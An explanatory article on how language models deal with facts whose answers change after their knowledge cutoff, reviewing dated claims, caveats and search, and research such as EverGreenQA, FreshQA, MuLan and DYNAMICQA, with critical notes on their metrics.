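# How language models recognize questions whose answers change and date what they say

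## Why an answer from a language model has a date

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the small piece of text likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A developer trains the model on a very large collection of text, which improves its predictions by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called weights or parameters. The model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date, as stated by its developer, after which the training data contains nothing.

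A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its weights alone, without searching the web or reading a supplied document. All of it comes from before the cutoff, but people use the model after the cutoff. This makes no difference for the boiling point of water, but the name of a minister, a tax rate or the newest version of a program may have changed since. An answer from memory therefore has a date, whether or not the reply shows it.

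### How a model comes to hold a fact

Language models learn facts gradually, and they retain a fact when repetition during training strengthens it faster than forgetting weakens it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, and added passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the training text. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase, and others appeared only once. After each step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right words in a test sentence. Each encounter with a passage raised the probability immediately, and the gain then faded as training moved on to other text.

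A model may need many repetitions to learn a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with small models and invented facts, test accuracy climbed quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 finished models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than 50, and checked the results against catalogues. For the 16 models in their main analysis, model size and the amount written on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy.

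This matters for dates because little has been written about events from the last weeks before the cutoff. If a minister took office in the final month, the training data may mention the new minister in a few documents and the predecessor in thousands, so the model may well name the predecessor. None of these experiments tested that case, but it would help explain why Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives two dates for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 has training data up to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, but its *reliable cutoff* is February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the reliable cutoff as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable".

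### Why the knowledge stops, and how long people go on using it

A developer could in principle keep training a finished model on new text. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a test of where models' knowledge ends, says major updates are rare because retraining a large model is often impractical and new data can damage what the model already learned, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) shows this damage on a small scale. When a Llama model with one billion parameters was trained on a set of new documents 100 times, its recall of the facts in them peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed. Its accuracy on unrelated tasks fell sharply within the first ten passes and did not recover. The experiment used a small model and a training method that needs little computing power, and a large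 laboratory can presumably do better. Still, *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a similar finding from earlier work on fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In that work, models were slow to learn facts that were new to them, and learning those facts could lead them to invent others.

So developers mostly leave the old model as it is, release a new one from time to time, and give both a search tool. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a recent model, describes keeping broad knowledge in the weights and using search for rare facts and recent information. OpenAI likewise directs developers to web search for information about events after a model's cutoff.

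Models stay in service long after their training data ends. The data ends some months before release, and Anthropic has deprecated most of its models around a year after release, meaning that it stopped recommending them and set a retirement date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still listed Haiku 4.5 as active in December 2026, 16 months after its data ended and 21 months after its reliable cutoff. Claude Fable 5.2, with a cutoff of June 2026, will not retire before November 9, 2027. Claude Opus 3's data ends in August 2023, yet Anthropic kept the model available on its website even after retiring it in January 2026.

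### Three judgements behind a well-dated answer

To date an answer well, a model has to get three things right: whether this kind of fact changes, when its own knowledge ends, and how much time has passed since then. An invented case shows how the errors differ. A model's knowledge ends in June 2025, when A is finance minister of country X, having replaced Z in September 2024. B replaces A in January 2026. In November 2026, somebody asks the model who the finance minister is.

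If the model misjudges only whether the fact changes, it treats the office like a capital city and replies with just A's name, which is out of date. Ministers are an easy case, since almost everyone knows that they change. Pęzik and colleagues give a harder one. They asked Llama 3.1, indirectly, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model relied on older and less protective US standards without noting that they might be out of date, although the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, some months after the model's knowledge appears to end. The question doesn't look like one about news. Researchers have therefore tried to sort questions in advance into evergreen ones, whose answers should not change, and mutable ones, whose answers can.

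Now suppose that the model gets this right but dates the end of its knowledge too late, at March 2026. It replies, "As of March 2026, the finance minister is A". That is false, and the date makes it look as if somebody had checked. Dating the answer too early can also make it false. "As of 2023, the finance minister was A" is wrong because Z held the office then. Such mistakes are fairly common, since the cutoff a model states often differs from the one that tests find.

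A model can also have its exact cutoff date right but mistake that date for today's. "As of June 2025, the finance minister is A" is then true, but the model has no reason to search for a newer answer or warn that this one may be outdated, and it may tell a user who mentions B that B is not the minister. Something similar happened in November 2025, when the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 without an internet connection. Its training data ran only through 2024, and Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model refused to accept that it was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery.

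The weights cannot contain the date on which somebody will ask a question. Developers can supply it in the *system prompt*, the instructions the model reads before each conversation. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested in two ways which year a model treats as the present. They asked it for the year, and they had it continue phrases such as "In 2027 there", where the choice between "was" and "will" shows whether it treats that year as past. With no date supplied, both measures gave a year within one year of the end of the model's later training data. Then they put a different year in the system prompt. A small model that they had trained to use such a line named the supplied year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses shifted to match for only 1.7%. Among other recent models, none of them very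 large, the best shifted its tenses for 53.3%. The results suggest that a model can state today's date correctly and still write as if it were earlier, though the study did not test whether this makes ordinary answers worse.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell which judgement failed. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists check news answers from four assistants in May and June 2025 and found that outdated information was one of the most common faults. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) lists replies that named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death, including one from Microsoft's Copilot that also gave the date he died. DW reported that ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. Other replies, written in May 2025, treated Donald Trump's re-election as still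 only a possibility. These assistants could search the web, so the errors may have come from a bad source or a misreading of a good one as easily as from outdated training data.

### Five replies to one question

In the same invented case, A is in office in June 2025, B takes over in January 2026, and the question comes in November 2026. A language model could give at least five kinds of reply.

| Reply | Wording | What it asserts | When it is false |
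|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "The finance minister of X is A." | A holds the office now | From the day B takes over |
| Dated claim | "In June 2025 the finance minister of X was A." | A held the office in June 2025 | Only if A did not hold it then |
| Answer with a caveat | "The finance minister of X is A, but this may have changed since my training." | A holds the office now, with some doubt | Its first half, from the day B takes over |
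| Abstention | "I don't know who holds the office now." | Nothing about X, only a limit of the model | If the model does have the answer |
| Answer after a search | "The finance minister of X is B, according to the ministry's website today." | B holds the office now, and a source supports this | If the page is out of date or the model misreads it |

The bare answer is the best of the five while A is still in office, because it is short and correct, but it looks exactly the same after A leaves. A newspaper has a date at the top of the page, so a reader who finds an old copy allows for its age. A chatbot writes its reply when the question is asked, so a fact from June 2025 looks new.

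A *temporal caveat* is a warning that an answer may be out of date. In the example, it usefully alerts the reader, but its wording would be the same whether the information was one month or three years old. A charitable reader will take the reply to mean "A, as far as the model's data goes", which is true, but a hasty reader will take the name and ignore the caveat. If the question had been about the capital of X, the caveat would be unhelpful or slightly misleading, since it would cast doubt on a fact that has not changed.

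*Abstention* means declining to give an answer because the model cannot support one. Abstaining avoids giving a wrong name, but it also withholds A's name from a reader who only wanted to know who ran the ministry in 2025, or who could have checked quickly with a name to start from. If the model has a search tool and does not use it, "I don't know" is true but wrongly suggests that nothing more could be done. The assistants in the EBU study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

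Only the answer after a search can contain B's name, because B was appointed after the training data ended. But the source that the search finds can also be out of date. Copilot's answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on an article from 2006. When a fact never changes, a search takes time and adds nothing.

A *dated claim* is a statement that includes the date for which the speaker asserts it. The bare answer "A holds the office" is about the present, which is later for each new reader, while the dated claim "A held the office in June 2025" is always about the same month. If B takes over in January 2026, the bare answer becomes false, but the dated claim remains true. The date protects the claim only against later changes. If B had already taken over in May 2025, too late to appear much in the training data, the model might still name A for June,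 and the dated claim would be false. The wording also matters a little, because "as of June 2025" can mean "from June 2025 onwards", which makes it a claim about the present too.

A true claim with a date can still mislead. Someone who asks who the minister *is*, and gets a name with a date attached, is likely to take the name as the answer and the date as a formality. How much the date should worry them depends on how often such posts change hands. Suppose, as an invented rate, that X had a one in three chance of replacing its finance minister each year. The chance that A was still in office 17 months later would then be about 56%. To make that estimate, a reader has to know the rate and notice the gap, and many will do neither.

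On January 3, 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about it. *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that ChatGPT flatly denied the event, while Claude first answered that it had not happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025. Claude's answer was true, but a reader who stopped there would have been as wrong about the event as ChatGPT's user. Claude then searched, found the morning's reports and summarized them. The Tow Center at Columbia University pointed out in the Columbia Journalism Review that ChatGPT's answers to the same question were not consistently out of date, so a knowledge cutoff does not fully explain its denial.

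## Sorting questions by whether their answers change: EverGreenQA

A program that could separate evergreen questions from mutable ones would show when a date, a caveat or a search is worth the reader's time. Researchers have either trained a small classifier on labelled questions or asked a large language model to sort them. Both methods require a definition of what counts as changing, and researchers' definitions vary.

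### The categories of FreshQA

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) proposed an early scheme in *FreshLLMs*. They collected 600 questions, named FreshQA, from researchers and paid freelancers, and divided them into four categories. A *never-changing* question, such as what breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping, has an answer that almost never changes. A *slow-changing* question, such as how many vehicle models Tesla offers, has an answer that typically changes over several years. A *fast-changing* question, such as what Brad Pitt's most recent film is, has an answer that typically changes within a year or less. A *false-premise* question assumes something untrue, such as in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, a tournament he did not play in.

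The never-changing, slow-changing and fast-changing categories describe how often an answer changes, while the false-premise category covers questions that assume something untrue. A question can move from one category to another. In 2023, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise, but it would become fast-changing if Musk married again. Vu and colleagues therefore promised regular updates and gave each question a date for its next review. To keep the updates manageable, they left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, which rules out share prices, for example.

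The label "never-changing" means only that an answer won't change in the future, so the answer may still be too new for a model to have learned. One such question asks whether Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family has entered the public domain in the United States. It did in 2023 and will presumably stay there, but a model whose training data ended in 2022 would have learned the opposite. *MERRIN* (2026), a test of web search that involves images as well as text, still uses the three speeds but adds the year in which each answer first became valid, which would show that the Woolf answer is too new for a model with a 2022 cutoff.

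### How linguists labelled EverGreenQA

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) reduced the scale to two labels, evergreen and mutable. Its dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 questions, 3,487 for training and 1,270 for testing. Most came from real users of an AI chat assistant during internal testing. Trained linguists labelled the questions and wrote reference answers. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to translate the Russian questions into English, and from English into French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese. Speakers of these languages checked 100 questions and found two small errors in the Chinese and none in the English, German, Hebrew or Arabic.

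As a rule of thumb, the linguists treated a fact that had stood for 20 to 30 years as settled, and in doubtful cases they relied on common sense about the field. A question about the largest lakes is evergreen because nobody is likely to discover a new largest lake. Astronomers do find larger stars, so a question about the largest known star is mutable. Other mutable questions ask for the year of the last solar eclipse, the start of Ramadan and Mike Tyson's age. A model that had today's date could work out Tyson's age from his date of birth, which never changes.

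### Training and testing the classifier

The classifier, EG-E5, is built on E5, a multilingual *encoder*, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning but does not write text. Training on the labelled questions adjusts the encoder so that these numbers distinguish evergreen from mutable questions. The classifier then gives each new question a probability of being evergreen. A single version handles all seven languages. During development, Pletenev and colleagues checked it on FreshQA, counting both slow-changing and fast-changing questions as mutable.

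They scored every sorter by *weighted F1*. For one label, say mutable, precision (P) is the share of questions sorted as mutable that really are mutable. Recall (R) is the share of the really mutable questions that the sorter finds. F1 combines them and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Weighted F1 averages the scores for the two labels according to how many questions carry each:

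$$F_{1,\text{weighted}} = \frac{n_E}{n}F_{1,E} + \frac{n_M}{n}F_{1,M}$$

Here $n_E$ and $n_M$ are the numbers of evergreen and mutable questions in the test set, and $n$ is their total. A perfect sorter scores 1. The random baseline scores 0.637 rather than 0.5, probably because one label is much more common. Pletenev and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the baseline, but guessing each label at random as often as it occurs would score 0.637 if about 76% of the questions had the same label.

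The language models each saw ten labelled examples before they classified a question. These are some of the averages over the seven languages:

| Sorter | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| EG-E5 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.838 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.791 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Random baseline | 0.637 |
| Phi-3 medium (4k version) | 0.503 |
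| Phi-3 medium (128k version) | 0.366 |

Larger models did better within the Llama and Gemma families, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 72-billion-parameter one. Both Phi-3 models scored below chance, which can happen when a classifier heavily favours the rarer label or doesn't reply in the required form. Two earlier trained classifiers, UAR and one based on a collection of Wikidata facts called MuLan, also fell below the baseline. The MuLan classifier scored 0.340. The paper gives UAR's average as 0.490, although UAR's seven scores average 0.607. Pletenev and colleagues suspect that both classifiers learned from unrealistic assumptions, since UAR's training treated whole datasets as evergreen.

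EG-E5 leads Llama 3.1 70B by only 0.03, and some of that lead comes from its training. The classifier learned from thousands of labels by the same linguists who labeled the test questions, while each language model saw ten. The prompt may also have hurt the language models. It described immutable answers as ones that almost never change, and mutable answers as ones that change over several years or less. An answer that changes every fifteen years fits neither description, though the linguists' rule would make it mutable. On FreshQA, where other people had written the questions, EG-E5 averaged 0.848, which is if anything too high, because the team had used those questions during development. The language models compared date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones.

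EG-E5 misclassified evergreen questions as mutable about twice as often as the reverse. This error is less harmful in an assistant, since it leads to a needless search or caveat, for example on a question about the area of Liechtenstein. Classifying a mutable question like "How many works has Stephen King written?" as evergreen is more harmful, because the assistant might then give an outdated number as if it were final. Classifying that question correctly requires knowing whether King is still alive, which its wording doesn't show. EG-E5 also had trouble with questions about 2023 and 2024, since it has no information about today's date. For example, a question about the best actor of 2024 has a settled answer in 2026 but didn't yet have one in the summer of 2024.

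### Uncertainty as a sign that an answer changes

A separate sorter would be unnecessary if a model were simply less sure of answers that change. Pletenev and colleagues tested this with 200 evergreen and 200 mutable questions, eleven open models and two measures of uncertainty. Both use the probabilities that a model gives to tokens, the small pieces of text from which it builds an answer. *Perplexity* depends on the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually produced:

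$$\text{PPL} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $p_1$ is the probability the model gave to the first token, $p_2$ is the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Perplexity would be 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and 2 if it gave every token a probability of one half.

*Mean token entropy* also takes in the tokens that the model could have chosen and did not:

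$$\bar{H} = \frac{H_1 + H_2 + \cdots + H_T}{T}, \qquad H_t = \sum_{v} q_t(v)\,\log\frac{1}{q_t(v)}$$

$H_t$ is the entropy at position $t$. The sum runs over every token $v$ in the model's vocabulary, and $q_t(v)$ is the probability of $v$ at that position. Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

The correlations with the linguists' labels ranged from 0.17 to 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.35 would account for only about 12% of the variation. Neither measure was consistently better. Pletenev and colleagues see a weak trend towards stronger correlations in larger models, but the small Llama 3.1 reached 0.33 on both measures, while the large one reached only about 0.2.

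A likely reason is that a model's uncertainty depends on how well it has learned an answer, which has little to do with how long the answer will stay correct. Its uncertainty can be low when it names a former minister as the current one, and high when it gives the date of an obscure battle, which will never change.

### Whether the label shows what a model knows

Pletenev and colleagues also claim that the label helps predict whether a model's answer is correct. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 500 questions from each of six older datasets and calculated five kinds of uncertainty score. Then they trained ordinary statistical classifiers to predict which answers were right, with and without EG-E5's probability as an extra input.

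They judged the predictions with three metrics. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. AUPRC measures how well a method keeps wrong answers out as it accepts more answers as correct. The prediction rejection ratio measures how much the average quality improves as the least trusted answers are removed.

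Pletenev and colleagues report that the best result involved the label in 16 of 18 comparisons, which cover six datasets and three measures, but their table shows that three of those 16 were ties with a method that did not use the label. In AUROC, the best method with the label beat the best one without it by at most 0.03, and it scored lower on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Adding the label to an uncertainty score raised AUROC in 17 of 30 cases, made no difference in 6 and lowered it in 7. The largest gain was from 0.56 to 0.70, and the largest loss was from 0.64 to 0.55.

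By itself, the label had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, which is chance. But it had the best AUPRC on four of the six datasets, and Pletenev and colleagues conclude that a model is likely to answer an evergreen question correctly. Their own accuracy figures seem inconsistent with that conclusion. Without extra documents, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 40% of the evergreen questions in Natural Questions and 11% of those in MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps.

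The high AUPRC may be an artifact of how the measure is calculated. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) warn in *Shared Doubt*, a study of confidence in several languages, that a common way of calculating AUPRC inflates it for a predictor that gives every answer the same score. Their constant-score baseline reached an AUPRC of 0.58 with an AUROC of 0.50, although the model it was judging, Qwen3 8B, answered at most 26% of the questions correctly in any language. EG-E5's probability could behave similarly on datasets made up mostly of evergreen questions. In the EverGreenQA table, methods with a higher AUROC tend to have a lower AUPRC, although the two would normally rise together. The AUPRC figures are therefore weak evidence, and the AUROC figures support a small and uneven benefit at most. A benefit of that size is roughly what one should expect, since many permanent facts are obscure.

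### When GPT-4o searched

The label was a much better predictor than the uncertainty scores of when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would choose to search the web. Pletenev and colleagues put the same 400 questions to it through its web interface and recorded each search. Its searches correlated at only 0.20 to 0.36 with the uncertainty scores, which came from the open models and not from GPT-4o, but at 0.66 with the linguists' labels and 0.77 with EG-E5's predictions. GPT-4o evidently tended to search when the answer could change.

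It is less clear why the model did so. Pletenev and colleagues suggest that it may represent internally whether an answer changes, or that it may follow a search policy sensitive to whether the answer changes. It could also have reacted to wording, because mutable questions often contain words like "next" or "last".

A later experiment supports the idea that wording matters. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave models 200 questions about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. However, 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and only one general question did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from -1 to 1, giving credit for searching and then answering correctly and penalizing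 most failures to search. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without one, so the cues explain part of the behaviour but not all of it.

Search instructions also affect how often a model searches. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 real prompts to three OpenAI models and swapped the search instructions that outsiders had extracted from their system prompts. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched on 634 prompts. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, it searched on 478, while GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with those same instructions. Changing the instructions made a difference, but changing the model made a larger one. The test of GPT-4o ran through the ordinary web interface, so it could not separate the effect of the model from that of its instructions.

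### Using a language model as the sorter

Researchers now also use large models to sort questions, mostly to find those with outdated answers in old test sets. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen 2.5 14B three times whether each question was time-sensitive and took the majority vote. Their prompt defines a time-sensitive question as one with a verifiable answer that can change. On 150 questions that people had also labelled, the model found every time-sensitive question and classified 90% of all the questions correctly. The reported F1 implies that about one in six of the questions it flagged was not time-sensitive. The researchers also appear to have used the same labels to choose the number of votes, so accuracy on new questions may be somewhat lower.

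*Shared Doubt* shows what a fuller prompt looks like. Kyriakou and colleagues wanted to test models on MKQA, a set of 10,000 questions from around 2019, without penalizing them for answers that had changed since. They had GPT-4.1 pick out the time-sensitive questions and removed them. The prompt tells GPT-4.1 to assume that somebody asked the question in or before 2019 and to decide whether the answer depends on when they asked. It lists the signs to look for:

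- the current date, the current year or recent events;
- relative expressions such as "latest" or "this year";
- a current role, ranking, statistic, record or version;
- a situation that is still going on.

Completed events and published works do not count. GPT-4.1 is given twelve examples, including the prime minister of Japan (yes) and the capital of Argentina (no), and must reply yes, no or uncertain without an explanation. The most practical part of the prompt is a test that a person could also apply: would the answer be the same in 2015, 2019 and 2024? Those dates span only nine years, so the test could easily miss an answer that changes every fifteen. Kyriakou and colleagues do not report how accurate this filter was. GPT-4.1's score of 0.807 on EverGreenQA suggests that the filter made some mistakes, although the prompt and the questions were different.

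These definitions do not always agree. The linguists behind EverGreenQA labelled "Which tea is the healthiest?" as mutable, while the prompt of Jiang and colleagues would probably exclude it as a matter of opinion. Their method classed 10% of Natural Questions and 2% of TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, as time-sensitive. EG-E5 classed 18% and 6% of its samples from the same sets as mutable. The samples and definitions differ, and EG-E5 also tends to err towards mutable. Researchers cleaning a test set can tolerate a classifier that flags too many questions, because they lose only a few usable ones. In a chatbot, each wrong flag could mean a pointless search or caveat.

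### What two labels leave out

GPT-4.1 wrote 1,449 of the questions in EverGreenQA, about 30%. Pletenev and colleagues added them because most of the original questions, which came from users, were mutable, and the linguists checked them. The main text describes the added questions as evergreen only, but according to an appendix, GPT-4.1 wrote both evergreen and mutable ones. If the main text is right, EG-E5 may have learned partly to recognize GPT-4.1's style rather than whether an answer changes. The appendix describes the questions as additions to the training data, so this would not have inflated the test score, but it could have made EG-E5 worse at recognizing real users' evergreen questions, which are the ones it most often got wrong.

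The label "mutable" also covers both the longest railway in the world and yesterday's exchange rate, which need very different caveats. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, used twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never". Llama 3.3 70B classified each of 4,031 questions thirteen times, and its most frequent choice became the label. Six students checked 240 questions, and their majority view matched 76% of the labels. Gemma 3 27B, the most accurate of the six models tested, picked the exact class for 52% of the questions and came within one class for 79%. Models of this size can apparently tell roughly how fast an answer changes, although this was measured against labels from another model.

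Some questions do not fit any single one of the twelve classes, because the rate at which their answers change varies. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games but cannot change between them. Piryani and colleagues call such questions *non-stationary* and count 1,121 of them, or 28%. The true share may be lower, because they put a question in this group whenever Llama's thirteen choices differed, and Llama may sometimes just have been unsure. For each of these questions, they described two situations, such as one in which the answer changes quickly and another in which it changes more slowly. Gemma classified both correctly only 15% of the time.

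Some answers hold for decades until something unusual happens. EG-E5's listed mistakes include classing "In what year was the last eruption of Mount Vesuvius?" as mutable. The linguists had labelled it evergreen, presumably because the last eruption was in 1944, but the volcano is still active, so the classifier was arguably right. Jiang and colleagues give an example where the answer has already changed. SelfAware, a test set released in 2023, lists China as the most populated country in the world, but the answer is now India. China had held that position for so long that, under a rule of 20 to 30 years, the question would have counted as evergreen until the year its answer changed.

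## Whether models store changeable facts differently: MuLan and its reproduction

EG-E5 sorts a question before any language model answers it. The answering model might do this itself if its internal calculations indicated that a fact can change, even when its reply is only a name. A developer could then use that signal to trigger a search or a caveat. It might work better than output uncertainty, which is only weakly related to whether an answer changes. Researchers have looked for such a signal in open models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect.

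### Three classes of fact in MuLan

Much of this work starts from MuLan, a set of about 47,000 incomplete statements that Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MULAN*, built from Wikidata. This public database stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Germany, capital, Berlin. The model gets the statement without the object and has to complete it. MuLan covers 35 relations in three classes:

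- 12 immutable relations with one answer, such as place of birth;
- 10 immutable relations with several answers, such as which countries border a country;
- 13 mutable relations, such as the head coach of a team.

The immutable relations with several answers serve as a control. Training data mixes text from different years, so some sentences place the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon at Juventus and others place him at Paris Saint-Germain. Similarly, some sentences say that Chile borders Argentina and others that it borders Peru. Both relations have several answers in the training data, but only Buffon's club changes. If a model handled clubs differently from birthplaces, the whole reason might be that a person has only one birthplace. The number of answers is a weaker explanation for a difference between clubs and borders.

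### How six models handled the three classes

Fierro and colleagues tested six models with seven billion parameters each. Each cell in the table lists the results for immutable facts with one answer, immutable facts with several answers, and mutable facts, in that order.

| Model | Answer score | Confidence | Share of updates that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 55.1 / 48.5 / 24.6 | 0.41 / 0.36 / 0.27 | 0.718 / 0.650 / 0.588 |
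| Alpaca | 53.1 / 49.9 / 31.8 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.734 / 0.862 / 0.845 |
| Llama 2 | 59.1 / 50.7 / 26.6 | 0.55 / 0.41 / 0.28 | 0.566 / 0.654 / 0.725 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 56.4 / 50.9 / 32.1 | 0.88 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.397 / 0.393 / 0.526 |
| Falcon | 50.9 / 45.2 / 17.3 | 0.37 / 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.449 / 0.382 / 0.610 |
| Falcon Instruct | 48.2 / 45.2 / 24.0 | 0.48 / 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.302 / 0.331 / 0.528 |

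The answer score measures how many words the reply shares with a correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. All six models scored much lower on mutable facts than on immutable ones. Outdated names do not explain the gap, because any holder listed in Wikidata, past or present, counted as correct. Missing entries in Wikidata explain some of it. When mutable facts with only one listed holder are excluded, Llama 2 Chat's score rises from 32.1 to 40.8, still well below its scores for immutable facts. The subjects of the mutable facts are also less well known, with Wikipedia pages in 65 languages on average, compared with 87 and 103 for the two immutable classes.

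Confidence here means the probability of the answer's first token. It was lowest for mutable facts in every model, but this may be because the models learned those facts less well. The models' internal representations give more direct evidence. At each layer, a model turns every token into a long list of numbers. Fierro and colleagues gave the models complete statements and took the numbers for the last token in the last layer. They used these to train a *probe*, a small classifier that tests whether the numbers contain a particular piece of information.

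The probe was trained on relations such as head coach and place of birth, then tested on relations absent from its training data. Its accuracy was typically 85% to 89% at separating mutable facts from immutable facts with one answer. When the immutable facts had several answers, its accuracy was 74% to 88%, depending on the model. A classifier given only the wording of the statements reached 64% and 60%, respectively. The probe also remained accurate among subjects of similar prominence, so differences in prominence did not explain the result either.

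The models therefore represent these kinds of fact differently, and the difference carries over to new relations. It is less certain that the difference reflects whether a fact can change. Fierro and colleagues labelled whole relations, so "residence" counts as mutable even for a writer who died a century ago. The probe may also have relied on other differences between the relations, such as whether the answer is usually a person or a place.

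The last column of the table shows how easily the models' answers could be changed. Fierro and colleagues chose facts that a model had answered correctly and with high confidence, then gave it a prompt of the form "Imagine that the head coach of X is Y. Then the head coach of X is". An update counted as successful if the model replied with exactly the new name. They expected mutable facts to be easier to update, and for four models they were. Alpaca's updates succeeded about equally often for mutable facts and for immutable facts with several answers, while the original LLaMA's succeeded least often for mutable facts. Some samples were small, with only 136 facts for Falcon.

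### The opposite result in DYNAMICQA

A few months later, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported in *DYNAMICQA* that new text changed models' answers less often for facts that change over time than for static ones. That would be a problem for search tools, which supply new text so that the model will rely on it over its memory. Their dataset has 2,495 temporal questions, 2,500 static ones and 694 on disputed matters. They gave three models a passage from Wikipedia, either unchanged or with the answer replaced by a similar one, and counted how often a model changed its answer to match. Llama 2 Chat did so in 78% of static cases and 61% of temporal ones. For Mistral the shares were 71% and 52%, and for Qwen2 61% and 45%.

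Marjanović and colleagues suggest that competing answers in the training text leave the model with an internal conflict that a single passage cannot easily resolve. In their data, the number of edits to a fact predicted resistance to such passages better than the subject's popularity did, though the correlation was only -0.27.

Fierro and colleagues used short artificial prompts and only facts that the model had memorized, while Marjanović and colleagues used natural passages and mostly questions that the models could not answer unaided. The two studies also chose their changeable facts differently, so either the method or the data could have caused the disagreement.

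### Each method on the other's data

Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, first repeated both studies and confirmed the main results of each. Then they exchanged the datasets. MuLan has no passages, so they had Llama 3.3 70B write some in the style of Wikipedia. These are their results for Llama 2 Chat, with MuLan's one-answer class as the unchanging facts:

| Method | Dataset | Unchanging facts | Changeable facts |
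|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine that" prompt | MuLan | 39% updated | 52% updated |
| "Imagine that" prompt | DYNAMICQA | 44% updated | 27% updated |
| Passage | MuLan | 70% persuaded | 80% persuaded |
| Passage | DYNAMICQA | 73% persuaded | 58% persuaded |

With either method, changeable facts were easier to shift in MuLan and harder in DYNAMICQA, so the disagreement comes mainly from the data. Other models mostly showed the same pattern. All three models that received passages shifted more on MuLan's mutable facts than on its immutable ones. With the "imagine that" prompt on DYNAMICQA, three of four models updated temporal facts less often, and the fourth, the base version of Llama 2, showed almost no difference.

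The likely cause is DYNAMICQA's definition of a temporal fact. Marjanović and colleagues called a fact temporal if its record showed more than one edit. But editors also correct mistakes and replace names with synonyms, even when the world has not changed. Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts had an edit count of just 2. Both classes also use the same relations, including the director of a film, which normally stays the same once the film is out. DYNAMICQA may therefore show that models resist new text about frequently edited facts, whether or not those facts change. Dey and colleagues present this as a plausible explanation, but they did not test it by relabeling the facts and repeating the experiment.

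They also tried three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, to see whether the results depend on the size of the model. On MuLan, the share of successful updates was as follows:

| Gemma 3 | Immutable, one answer | Immutable, several answers | Mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.694 | 0.462 | 0.687 |
| 4 billion | 0.377 | 0.244 | 0.474 |
| 12 billion | 0.438 | 0.321 | 0.437 |

Dey and colleagues conclude that mutable facts are harder to update than one-answer facts at the smallest and largest sizes. But the differences are only 0.007 and 0.001, so they are safer to treat as ties. Mutable facts were easier to update than the several-answer control at all three sizes.

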